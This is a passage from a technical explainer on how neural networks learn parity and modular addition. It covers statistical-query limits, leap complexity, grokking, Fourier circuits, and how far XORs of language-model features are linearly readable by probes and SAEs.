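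*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) studies the cases between these extremes. It assumes that the computer clips each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1, then rounds it to a multiple of a small number ρ. If the batch size b is less than 1/(8ρ), gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any learning algorithm that uses examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries. The range between these thresholds remains open.

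One example can change a batch average by about 1/b. When ρ is finer than 1/b, the rounded gradient can still show the effect of individual examples. The random error in a batch average is about 1/√b, and when ρ is much coarser than this error, rounding hides the difference between the batch average and the average over all possible data. With ten bits of precision, ρ is about 0.001, the first threshold is a batch of 128 examples, and 1/ρ² is about a million. Each additional bit of precision doubles the first threshold. The same holds when training uses the whole dataset at every step, with the size of the dataset in place of b, so small batches are not essential as long as the arithmetic is precise enough.

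These networks are mathematical constructions, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use one in place of the algorithm it imitates. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which don't contain a Gaussian elimination routine. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that such training fails whenever the target function has negligible correlation with a random network, even without noise or rounding. If so, SQ theory would be a good guide to ordinary training even where its theorems don't strictly apply.

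Gradient methods can learn parity in some cases, although this theory is sometimes summarised as saying they never can. Small batches or precise arithmetic can get around the barrier in principle. When k is small and fixed, the computation needed grows only polynomially with n, and networks do learn small parities in ordinary training runs. The theorem also assumes that the hidden set could be any of a huge number of sets and that the bits are uniformly random. If you know the set in advance, you can initialise the network with the right circuit. If the bits are biased, they reveal information about the hidden set, as Cornacchia and Mossel found.

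### Partial credit

Finding only some of the relevant bits in a parity task does not improve a learner's predictions. Changing the task so that each correct step improves them can remove this difficulty.

Suppose the label is a number that adds up parities of increasing length:

y = (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀)/10

The last term is a ten-bit parity, and the learner again doesn't know which ten of the 100 bits are involved or in what order. It can first measure the correlation of y with each single bit. This is 0.1 for x₁ and zero for all the others, so a tolerance of 0.01 is enough to identify x₁. The learner then multiplies x₁ by each of the remaining 99 bits and measures the correlation of each product with y, which is nonzero only for x₁x₂. It continues adding one bit at a time until it has the full ten-bit product. This takes at most 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 queries, compared with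 at least 1.7 billion for the ten-bit parity alone.

Functions like this have the staircase property, meaning that each term adds only one new bit to those in earlier terms. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) shows that, in one standard idealised model of training, a slightly more general form of this property is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network to learn a function of a few hidden bits with a number of examples proportional to n.

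The same three authors turned this into a scale in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). To find a function's leap complexity, write it as a sum of parities and put the terms in the order that makes the largest jump as small as possible, where a jump is the number of new bits that a term introduces. Some examples are:

| Function | Largest jump |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 |
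| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂…x₁₀ | 9 |
| x₁x₂…x₁₀ | 10 |

They conjectured that when the number of relevant bits is fixed, stochastic gradient descent needs about n^max(L, 2) steps, up to logarithmic factors, to learn a function with leap complexity L. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, under some technical assumptions about how training proceeds. In this picture, the loss falls in stages. It stays nearly flat until the network learns the next group of bits, then drops, and the flat stretch is longer when the leap is larger.

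Leap complexity is a better guide to what a network can learn than the number of bits involved. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀ depends jointly on ten bits but has a leap of only 1, so it should be easier to learn than the parity of three bits. A network could therefore learn a complicated joint computation fairly easily if learning the simpler steps towards it also reduced the training loss. We find it hard to tell how often ordinary text makes those steps useful, because we rarely know which joint computations a language model has learnt.

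### Labels for the steps in between

Partial credit can also come from showing the learner intermediate results. Suppose each training example includes the running parity after two relevant bits, after three, and so on up to ten. The task then splits into nine small problems, because each running parity is the XOR of two values the learner can already see. Testing every pair of input bits and earlier results at each step takes fewer than 50,000 tests in total, compared with 17 trillion possible sets of ten bits.

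For a language model, the intermediate results can be a chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a one-layer transformer that splits a parity into a tree of two-bit XORs. They proved that without intermediate supervision, any gradient method with limited precision needs a very large number of steps. A single gradient update was enough when the loss also covered the intermediate results and the model received the correct earlier results at each stage. When the model had to generate the whole chain itself, it could still learn efficiently as long as it used additional data to check its intermediate steps.

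*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen et al., 2024) similarly showed that, in its setting, a transformer could learn parity from a polynomial number of examples with a chain of thought but needed exponentially many without one. The model was large enough to compute parity either way, so the chain affected learning, not expressive power. Each step in the chain depended on only a few earlier tokens, and the trained model's attention became sparse too, which made it easier to interpret.

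In both cases, however, the supervision supplies the information that is hard to find, because someone has to know which bits are relevant to label the intermediate parities. These results show that a network can easily learn parity from a teacher who already knows how to compute it, but not that it can discover parity from final answers alone.

### Learning a function and inspecting a network

The SQ bound applies to a learner that must find an unknown function from random examples. Someone who inspects a network that already computes the function has other options. Suppose a network outputs the parity of ten of its 100 input bits, and we can set the bits ourselves. We can run it once with every bit off, then once with each bit on by itself. The output changes only for the ten relevant bits, so 101 runs reveal the whole set. A linear probe on a later layer may also be able to read the parity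 directly.

The barrier applies again if we train a nonlinear probe by gradient descent, using only labelled random examples, on activations from before the network has computed the parity. The probe then has to learn the parity itself, which involves the same search over sets of bits.

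## What networks trained on parity and modular addition compute

Gradient descent would need an unrealistic number of queries to find a large hidden parity, but it can find small ones. Researchers have trained many networks on small parities and on the closely related task of modular addition, then studied how training found the answer and how the trained networks compute it.

### Small parities are learnable

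Barak and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of k relevant bits among n, for n = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4. Their fifteen main configurations included two-layer ReLU networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single neurons with a zigzag or sine-wave activation, and networks that multiply k weighted sums together. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Small transformers also learned these parities, but only with batches of 16 or more examples. ReLU networks with just k hidden units learned them too, although Peri and colleagues later found that such networks failed in their own training runs.

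The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The statistical query bound has the same form, so training was close to the theoretical limit on these small problems. The exponent was higher for larger n.

In most configurations, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Training did not appear to be a random search for the right set of bits, which would be as likely to succeed on the first try as on any later one. Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs, and runs that began from the same weights finished at similar times even when trained on different examples.

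A network with 100 hidden units learned the parity of three bits out of 50 even when 49% of its training labels were wrong. Gaussian elimination breaks down when labels are noisy, so the networks were not using something like it either.

### The gradient signal behind a flat loss

The explanation that Barak and colleagues propose starts with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1. Suppose training tries to increase the average of the label times the neuron's output. Gradient descent then pushes weight i in proportion to

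E[χ_S(x) · xᵢ · M(x)]

where χ_S is the hidden parity in plus/minus form and M(x) is 1 when most of the inputs are +1 and 0 otherwise. If bit i is in S, then xᵢ appears twice in the product and cancels, because xᵢ² = 1. The push is then the correlation between M and a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is not in S, the push is the correlation between M and a parity of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with short parities than with long ones, so the relevant weights get a stronger push.

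With five inputs, two of them relevant, the push is +3/16 on each relevant weight and −1/16 on each of the others. A single accurate gradient is therefore enough to identify both bits, even though neither bit says anything about the label by itself. (When k is odd, both correlations are zero in this example, and the neuron needs an offset to break the symmetry.)

The signal shrinks quickly as k grows. With 101 inputs and ten relevant bits, the push on a relevant weight is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is ten times the push on an irrelevant weight, but a learner would have to average over hundreds of trillions of examples to detect it.

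For small k, the signal can build up over many steps. A steady signal moves a weight in proportion to the number of steps, while random errors move it in proportion to the square root of that number. Barak and colleagues therefore tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This hidden progress measure rose steadily while the loss was flat, and it rose differently when they trained the same network on random labels.

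To see why the loss doesn't register this progress, consider an idealised network that Barak and colleagues analysed exactly. It divides the inputs into k groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum over each group, and multiplies the k sums together. If training follows the exact average gradient, the irrelevant weights never move. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. For k = 3, with every weight starting at 1, this gives

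dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t)

Training is complete at t = 1. The relevant weight grows from the first moment, but it has little effect on the network's guesses until it is large compared with the combined effect of the other weights in its group. With 100 inputs per group, the equations give roughly these error rates:

| Time t | Relevant weight v | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
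| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weight has doubled but the error rate has barely changed, so the loss alone would not show that the network is learning.

### Width, data, time and luck

Very wide networks had little advantage in these experiments, which used fresh examples at every step. Barak and colleagues tried up to three million hidden units and found that the time to learn a three-bit parity levelled off as width increased. Extra width mostly prevented unusually slow runs.

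With a fixed dataset, width matters much more. Edelman and colleagues began with a version of the statistical query bound that combines several resources in one formula. Suppose a network has r weights and trains for T steps, with worst-case errors of size τ in each gradient. For at least one k-bit parity, the chance that training picks up any information about it is at most

2rT / (τ² × number of possible k-bit sets)

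For ten hidden bits out of 100, a network with a million weights that trains for 100 steps on 10,000 examples (so τ is about 0.01) has at most a 12% chance of success. With ten times as many weights, steps or examples, the bound would no longer rule out success, but it would not guarantee it.

Edelman and colleagues also proved that a wider network can learn from fewer examples. In their construction, each hidden neuron starts out connected to only s randomly chosen inputs. Most neurons miss some of the k relevant bits, but a few include all of them, and a wider network has more of these "lottery tickets". A lottery ticket needs on the order of sᵏ⁻¹ examples to find the relevant bits, compared with nᵏ⁻¹ for a neuron connected to all n inputs. For n = 100, k = 4 and s = 20, about one neuron in 800 is a lottery ticket, and by this scaling it needs 125 times fewer examples.

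They then trained ordinary two-layer networks about 200,000 times, varying the width from 10 to 100,000 and the dataset from 100 examples to a million. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps. Conventional theory predicts the opposite, since a larger network has more ways to fit its training data without learning the rule. In some settings, a larger dataset made success less likely.

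These results are compatible with those of Barak and colleagues. Even an unlucky neuron eventually accumulates enough signal when examples are unlimited, but only lucky neurons can when examples are limited, and the network's width determines how many it has.

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a suitably designed network can learn k-sparse parity with about nᵏ queries in total, which matches the theoretical lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The network needs on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples, while the earlier proof by Barak and colleagues needed nᵏ⁺¹. The number of neurons is exponential in k but does not depend on n.

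Their method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and sets small entries to zero, so relevant weights all grow at the same speed while irrelevant ones shrink. Training approximates a network with one neuron for each of the 2ᵏ sign patterns of the relevant bits. Each neuron raises its weighted sum to the power k. For two bits, the four neurons together compute

2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

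which has the same sign as the parity. The design depends on knowing k in advance, because k sets the activation function, so it does not show that ordinary training would be this efficient.

### Why transformers avoid depending on every input

A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits whose flip would change the output. The parity of all n bits has sensitivity n at every input, while a k-sparse parity has sensitivity k. A majority vote over 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a single flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied.

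*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of a long input occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. Small changes to the weights would stop such a transformer from computing the same function. Training is therefore biased towards less sensitive functions, which helps explain why transformers have trouble learning parity on long strings even though they can express it.

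In a transformer built by hand, an attention layer that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 positions outputs the average of the bits, not their sum. Strings with 500 and 501 ones give outputs that differ by only 0.001. To compute parity, the MLP layer has to fit a zigzag with about a thousand turns as the average goes from 0 to 1. An error of 0.1% in the scale is enough to confuse 1,000 ones with 999 and reverse the answer.

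This bias makes it unlikely that a language model computes the exact parity of hundreds of properties in a single pass. The bias is much weaker for joint functions of two, three or four properties. A model can also avoid it by using a chain of thought to split the parity into small steps.

### A small subnetwork takes over

A network trained on a limited dataset can fit all its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. Power and colleagues drew attention to this in 2022, when they trained two-layer transformers on small algorithmic tasks. Test accuracy often jumped long after training accuracy had reached 100%, a phenomenon they named grokking.

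Barak and colleagues saw grokking on sparse parity too, but only with datasets of intermediate size. Training and test accuracy rose together when there was plenty of data, and the network never learned the parity when there was too little. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, allowed networks to generalise from smaller datasets, but too much of it prevented them from learning at all.

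Merrill and colleagues studied networks as they grokked a three-bit parity. Each network took 40 input bits, had 1,000 hidden neurons and trained on 1,000 examples. At several points in training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until any further removal would change the network's predictions. Early on, the networks needed a large share of their neurons. That number fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped, and by the end of training the five networks needed 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

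The surviving neurons had not stood out for most of training. Shortly before the jump, their weights began to grow rapidly, while the weights of the neurons that had dominated during memorisation shrank. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that computes the parity.

The networks' sizes suggest that they learned pattern detectors. A full set for three bits takes eight neurons, and Merrill and colleagues found a variant that needs six. Adding up the bits would take only four neurons in their setup, but none of the networks learned that circuit. The evidence is indirect because Merrill and colleagues inferred the algorithm from the number of neurons and did not decode each one. If this inference is right, training produced a circuit that is easier to read, neuron by neuron, than the smallest one available.

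The dense subnetwork did more than memorise, at least on the related task of modular addition. Before grokking, a transformer's test accuracy matched the share of test questions it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. It had apparently learnt that a + b = b + a before it learnt to add. On modular division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, test accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

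### Addition as rotation

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number, called the modulus, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Parity is addition modulo 2. Modular addition resembles parity for any modulus, because knowing one of the two numbers gives no information about the result.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) decoded a one-layer transformer that had learnt to add modulo 113. It had 512 MLP neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted these pairs but took around 10,000 passes through them to generalise to the rest.

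The finished network places each number on a circle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with every possible answer. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. On a circle with seven evenly spaced points, 5 sits at five-sevenths of a turn and 4 at four-sevenths. Their coordinates (cosine, sine) are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). Two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the summed angle:

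cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

In this example, the identities give (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2. The products are the nonlinear step. For addition modulo 2, the two points sit at opposite ends of the circle and every sine is zero, so the first identity reduces to a product of two signs, as in the plus/minus form of parity.

The network then scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the computed sum. It repeats the calculation at several frequencies, where frequency k means going around the circle k times while counting from 0 up to the modulus. In our example, frequencies 1 and 2 give these scores:

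| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Both waves peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but with a modulus of 113 the correct answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the next-best one. The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

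Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, carried nearly everything the network used. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple function of a single frequency.

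After decoding the algorithm, the researchers traced how it formed during training. They measured the loss using only the five key frequencies, and the training loss with those frequencies removed. By both measures, the new circuit was replacing memorisation between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sudden improvement on test data came afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

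*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which both circuits fit the training data but weight decay favours the more efficient one. This account predicted two new effects that experiments confirmed. A network can lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on a smaller dataset, and it can grok only partially when the two circuits are about equally efficient.

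These measures, however, are seriously limited as a warning system, because researchers could construct them only after decoding the final network. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would occur. The weight-movement measure from the parity experiments needs no decoding, but it does not show what the network is learning.

### One algorithm or several

Later work has found the same circles in other architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) reports that recurrent networks also add numbers by combining frequencies, and that they tolerate losing any one frequency but fail as more are removed. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the frequencies combine in something like a majority vote to determine the answer. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (2026), Dalal, Rathod and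 Rangamani added a training penalty that favours a few frequencies, which bypassed grokking and made training up to three times faster.

Researchers have disagreed about how networks combine the circles. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues named the angle-adding method the "clock" and described an alternative, the "pizza", in which the network adds the two points as vectors. The sum of points at angles α and β lies along the line at angle (α + β)/2, and its length is 2|cos((α − β)/2)|. The MLP must then double this angle to get the answer.

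It can do so by spreading the work over many ReLU neurons that respond to different directions φ. Writing u for α + β, their combined output approximates the integral

∫ |cos(u/2 + φ)| cos 2φ dφ = (4/3) cos u

taken over a full turn. Each neuron supplies one thin slice of the integral, so no single neuron represents the answer. If the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, the vectors cancel and that frequency provides no information, which leaves the others to settle the answer.

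Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, while those with fixed, uniform attention learned the pizza algorithm. This was discouraging for interpretability because, if small changes to a network lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same simple task, decoding one network reveals little about others.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference is superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares what all these networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to use this way. Instead, each neuron fires for a set of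 answers that are close together on its own frequency's circle, and the correct answer is the one that fits all the sets.

They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that for a modulus of 113, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of 0.4, where the maximum score is 4. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies, which is consistent with this result.

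In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and analysed each group's inputs to the ReLU. In both the "clock" and the "pizza" model, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc that vector addition produces, not the circle that a true clock would produce. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but ordinary training does not produce it.

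The two papers come from largely the same group, so an independent check would be useful. Their finding is compatible with much of the earlier analysis, because Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the summed angle after the ReLU, whereas the disc appears before it. On either account, the answer becomes linearly readable after the MLP, as in the hand-built parity circuit.

### Decoded, but not sparse

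Nanda and colleagues could read the transformer's answer from ten linear features after the MLP. But these features aren't sparse. Almost every pair of numbers gives a nonzero cosine and sine at all five frequencies, so nearly all ten are active on every input. The same information is spread over hundreds of neurons, none of which represents an answer such as 37. The sparsity penalty pushes an SAE toward a different description of these activations.

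*How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes a network that performed modular addition and, as a separate task, reconstructed sparse inputs. For the addition task, 99.5% of the variation lay in four dimensions, which corresponded to two circles. In an SAE with 28 latents trained on the network's activations, six latents handled the sparse reconstruction task, and the other 22 tiled the surface formed by combining the two circles.

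The SAE therefore picked up the addition task but divided a simple four-dimensional structure into 22 patches. Each patch is a local detector, like the pattern detectors for parity, and a list of them does not show that they form two circles or that the network uses the circles to add. The same paper found that a geometric measure could distinguish the tiling latents from the others almost perfectly, so it may be possible to flag this kind of fragmentation without knowing the task. That result comes from one small network whose correct decomposition the researchers already knew.

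Knowing the task was also important to the original decoding. Nanda and colleagues knew that the network was adding numbers and could run it on every possible input, which made it natural to look for periodic patterns. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), which applied a different decomposition method to a modular addition transformer, also relied on Fourier analysis to label the features. In a language model, researchers can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and they usually don't know in advance which computation to look for.

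## How many joint properties one layer can make readable

The networks trained on parity stored the answer along a readable direction because training rewarded them for it. A language model gets no such reward for the XOR of two arbitrary properties, such as whether a sentence begins with "Alice:" and whether it contains "not". So you would expect a linear probe to find only a few useful XORs.

In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks set out to refute a claim by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind that a language model which linearly represents two features will also linearly represent their XOR, even when it has no obvious use for it. Shah had meant this about one experiment, and only guessed that XORs were a common pattern. Marks tested the general version, and it held in every case he tried.

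### Probes for XORs with no apparent use

Marks used 1,500 statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", together with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the pairs and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on 80% of LLaMA-2-13B's layer-14 activations at the final full stop. The probe for "begins with Alice" XOR "contains not" was perfectly or almost perfectly accurate on the remaining 20%. A probe that only detects whether at least one of the two properties is present would be 75% accurate.

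The result held when Marks moved the names to the end of the statement, and when he replaced the statements with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In another test, he subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without "not". No linear probe can then detect "not" with good accuracy, but the probes for XORs of "not" with other properties still worked.

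In the most informative control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of LLaMA's matrices, which erases what the model learned but keeps the rough statistics of its weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, since the same word always enters the network as the same vector, but the XOR probe no longer beat 75%. So the XOR was readable in the original model because of something it had learned, not just because of depth and random nonlinearity.

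Other attempts gave weaker results. In a preliminary test on a company's internal model, probes detected a name and the sentiment of an Amazon review with over 90% accuracy each, but reached at most 75% on the XOR of the two. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, a probe exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. So XOR directions are common but probably not universal.

In a later experiment, reported in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) gave two other Pythia models sentences stating whether A, B and C were true. They trained a linear probe for each of the three, then tried to compute joint properties from the three probe scores. A linear function of the scores was enough for AND and for majority. XOR needed a quadratic function and three-way parity a cubic one, at all six layers they tested in each model. But the three scores leave out nearly everything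 in the activation, including any separate direction for the XOR. The experiment confirmed that XOR is not linear in its inputs, which doesn't contradict Marks, who was asking whether the model had already computed the XOR.

### The missing corner of the parallelogram

A linear readout fails on XOR when the four combinations of two bits put the activation at the corners of an exact parallelogram. Suppose the fourth corner is slightly out of place:

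h = h₀ + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + b₁b₂v

Here v is the extra shift that occurs only when both bits are on. If v does not lie in the plane of a₁ and a₂, some probe is perpendicular to both of them but not to v, and it reads b₁b₂, the AND of the two bits. The XOR follows, because

XOR = b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂

and all three terms are now linearly readable. The model doesn't have to compute XOR at all. Any systematic interaction between the two properties will do, as long as v is large compared with the other variation along its direction.

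Such an interaction could arise in many ways. The AND itself may be useful to the model, as with the first name "Michael" and the surname "Jordan". That is hard to believe for "Alice" and "not", but thousands of other useful features might each correlate slightly with the combination, and a probe could add up their signals. Marks favoured this explanation, although he found it surprising that the sum would be clean enough for near-perfect accuracy. The two properties may also compete. If one attention head carries information about both, it may carry a little less about each when both are present.

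Fabien Roger tried a simpler version, passing random vectors of +1s and −1s through ten untrained MLPs. XORs of the inputs became readable only when the vectors contained many copies of each input. Real models also store information redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

*Compressed Computation* shows how training for one joint property makes others readable. Its toy network had 100 inputs, of which three were on at a time, and learned to output the AND of every pair. Almost every weight into a given neuron took one of two values, one positive and one negative, with no visible pattern. For any two inputs, the 1,000 neurons therefore fall into four groups: A (positive weights for both), B1 and B2 (positive for one only) and C (negative for both). With typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and an offset of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, the groups respond as follows:

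| Bits | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 6.67(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fifth column of numbers is AND, which the network was trained to output. The last is XOR, which also became readable, though the network wasn't trained to output it. In the real network the other inputs add noise, which averages out over the many neurons in each group. The same design works for three inputs with eight groups, but the error grows quickly. With ten or more inputs on at a time, training began to produce cruder solutions that mostly added the inputs.

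Shah thought that some XORs are useful and the rest are by-products. If a, b and their XOR are all readable, then so is every other Boolean function of a and b, which gives later layers more functions to use. He expected both kinds of XOR to be weaker than the features they come from, and to get weaker as more features are combined. Marks's data fit the first prediction. When he ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" came first and "Alice" third, while their XOR began to appear only around the sixth.

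### When the XOR misleads a probe

XOR directions can make a probe unreliable on new data. Suppose we train a probe for property a on texts where property b never varies. If we write each property as +1 or −1, their XOR is the product ab, which on this data always equals a or always equals −a. The probe can therefore fit the training labels equally well using either a or the XOR.

Suppose the model stores a with strength 1 and the XOR with strength r, along perpendicular directions. If b is fixed at +1 in the training data, the activation there is (a, ra), and the probe with the widest margin has weights (1, r), which give a score of a(1 + r²). When b flips, the activation becomes (a, −ra) and the score becomes a(1 − r²).

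| Strength of XOR, r | Score in training | Score after b flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01a | 0.99a |
| 0.5 | 1.25a | 0.75a |
| 1 | 2a | 0 |
| 2 | 5a | −3a |

At equal strength, the probe does no better than chance. This worried Marks because a model has a great many features and no training set varies all of them. Yet probes often work on new data, and a weak XOR explains why. At r = 0.5, the margin shrinks but every answer is still right. Marks's probe for true statements, trained on statements beginning with "Alice:", worked well on statements beginning with "Bob:".

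It did much worse when he trained it on plain statements and tested it on negated ones. Here the XOR has a natural meaning. "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true and contains "not", and the XOR of those two properties is whether Oslo is in Venezuela. A model plausibly computes that before it accounts for the "not".

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards, with true statements below false ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation, which is the XOR, explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, while the direction that tracks truth with or without negation explained about 10%. Taking the ratio of the two as r² gives 3.8, and the formula predicts a reversal at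 that value. By the middle layers, the truth direction dominated, and probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones. An XOR is therefore not always the weaker, derived feature, since it was stronger in this model's early layers, where the model had not yet computed truth.

### A budget shared by all parities

Three features have four XORs, three of pairs and one of all three. N features have 2ᴺ parities, counting each single feature and the constant "parity" of no features. A short argument rules out the possibility that models make every parity readable, which would mean they hold exponentially more than anyone had thought.

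Suppose the N features are independent and each is on half the time. In plus/minus form, the parities are then perpendicular functions of length 1, as in the statistical query argument. A linear readout w · h + b is a weighted sum of d + 1 functions of the input, namely the d entries of the activation and a constant. All possible readouts therefore lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. Choose perpendicular functions u₁, …, u_D of length 1 that span this space, with D at most d + 1. The best readout of a parity χ_S is its projection onto the space, which explains this fraction of its variance:

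R²_S = E[u₁χ_S]² + E[u₂χ_S]² + … + E[u_Dχ_S]²

(For the constant, count it as fully explained.) Now add up R²_S over all the parities. By the Parseval bound, each u contributes at most 1 in total, so

sum of R²_S over all parities ≤ d + 1

All the parities share the layer's fixed capacity for linear readout. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, extends this limit to functions that are only nearly perpendicular and traces the argument back at least to 1993. The limit holds however large the readout weights are. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020), which has parities as its first example, used a similar argument to remove an earlier result's restriction on the size of the learned weights.

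An SAE can raise the budget, because its latents are nonlinear functions of the activation. A readout of M latents and a constant has a budget of M + 1. The table gives the highest possible average R² for an activation with 4,096 entries, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and for a dictionary of 131,072 latents.

| Features N | Parities | Activation, d = 4,096 | Dictionary, M = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | no limit | no limit |
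| 16 | 65,536 | 6.3% | no limit |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.39% | 12.5% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.0004% | 0.012% |

The dictionary figures assume very favorable conditions. The readout must be able to combine all the latents, and the latents must be chosen to span as many parities as possible, whereas an SAE trains its latents to reconstruct activations. Reading every layer at once has the same ceiling, since 32 layers of 4,096 numbers also come to 131,072.

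Some nonlinear probes have a similar limit. A kernel probe scores a new activation by its similarity to n labelled examples, so its possible outputs span at most n dimensions. Hsu shows that a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)2ᴺ examples to guarantee an average squared error of ε on every parity of N bits. With 10,000 examples and 20 features, a kernel probe could explain less than 1% of the variance on average.

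Some parities can be perfectly readable even when the average is low. Twenty features give 20 singles, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, or 1,350 parities in all. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could make all of these perfectly readable and still have room for over half of the 4,845 four-way parities. It would then have no dimensions left for the other million or so. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) notes that this style of argument shows that most of the functions are hard to approximate, not just one of them.

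With enough features, a layer cannot make even all their pairwise XORs readable. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, 90 features and their 4,005 pairwise XORs use 4,095 dimensions, so a 91st feature and its XORs would not fit. In LLaMA-2-13B, with 5,120 dimensions, the limit is 100 features. Marks's finding therefore cannot hold for every pair of features if a model has more independent, balanced features than this limit allows.

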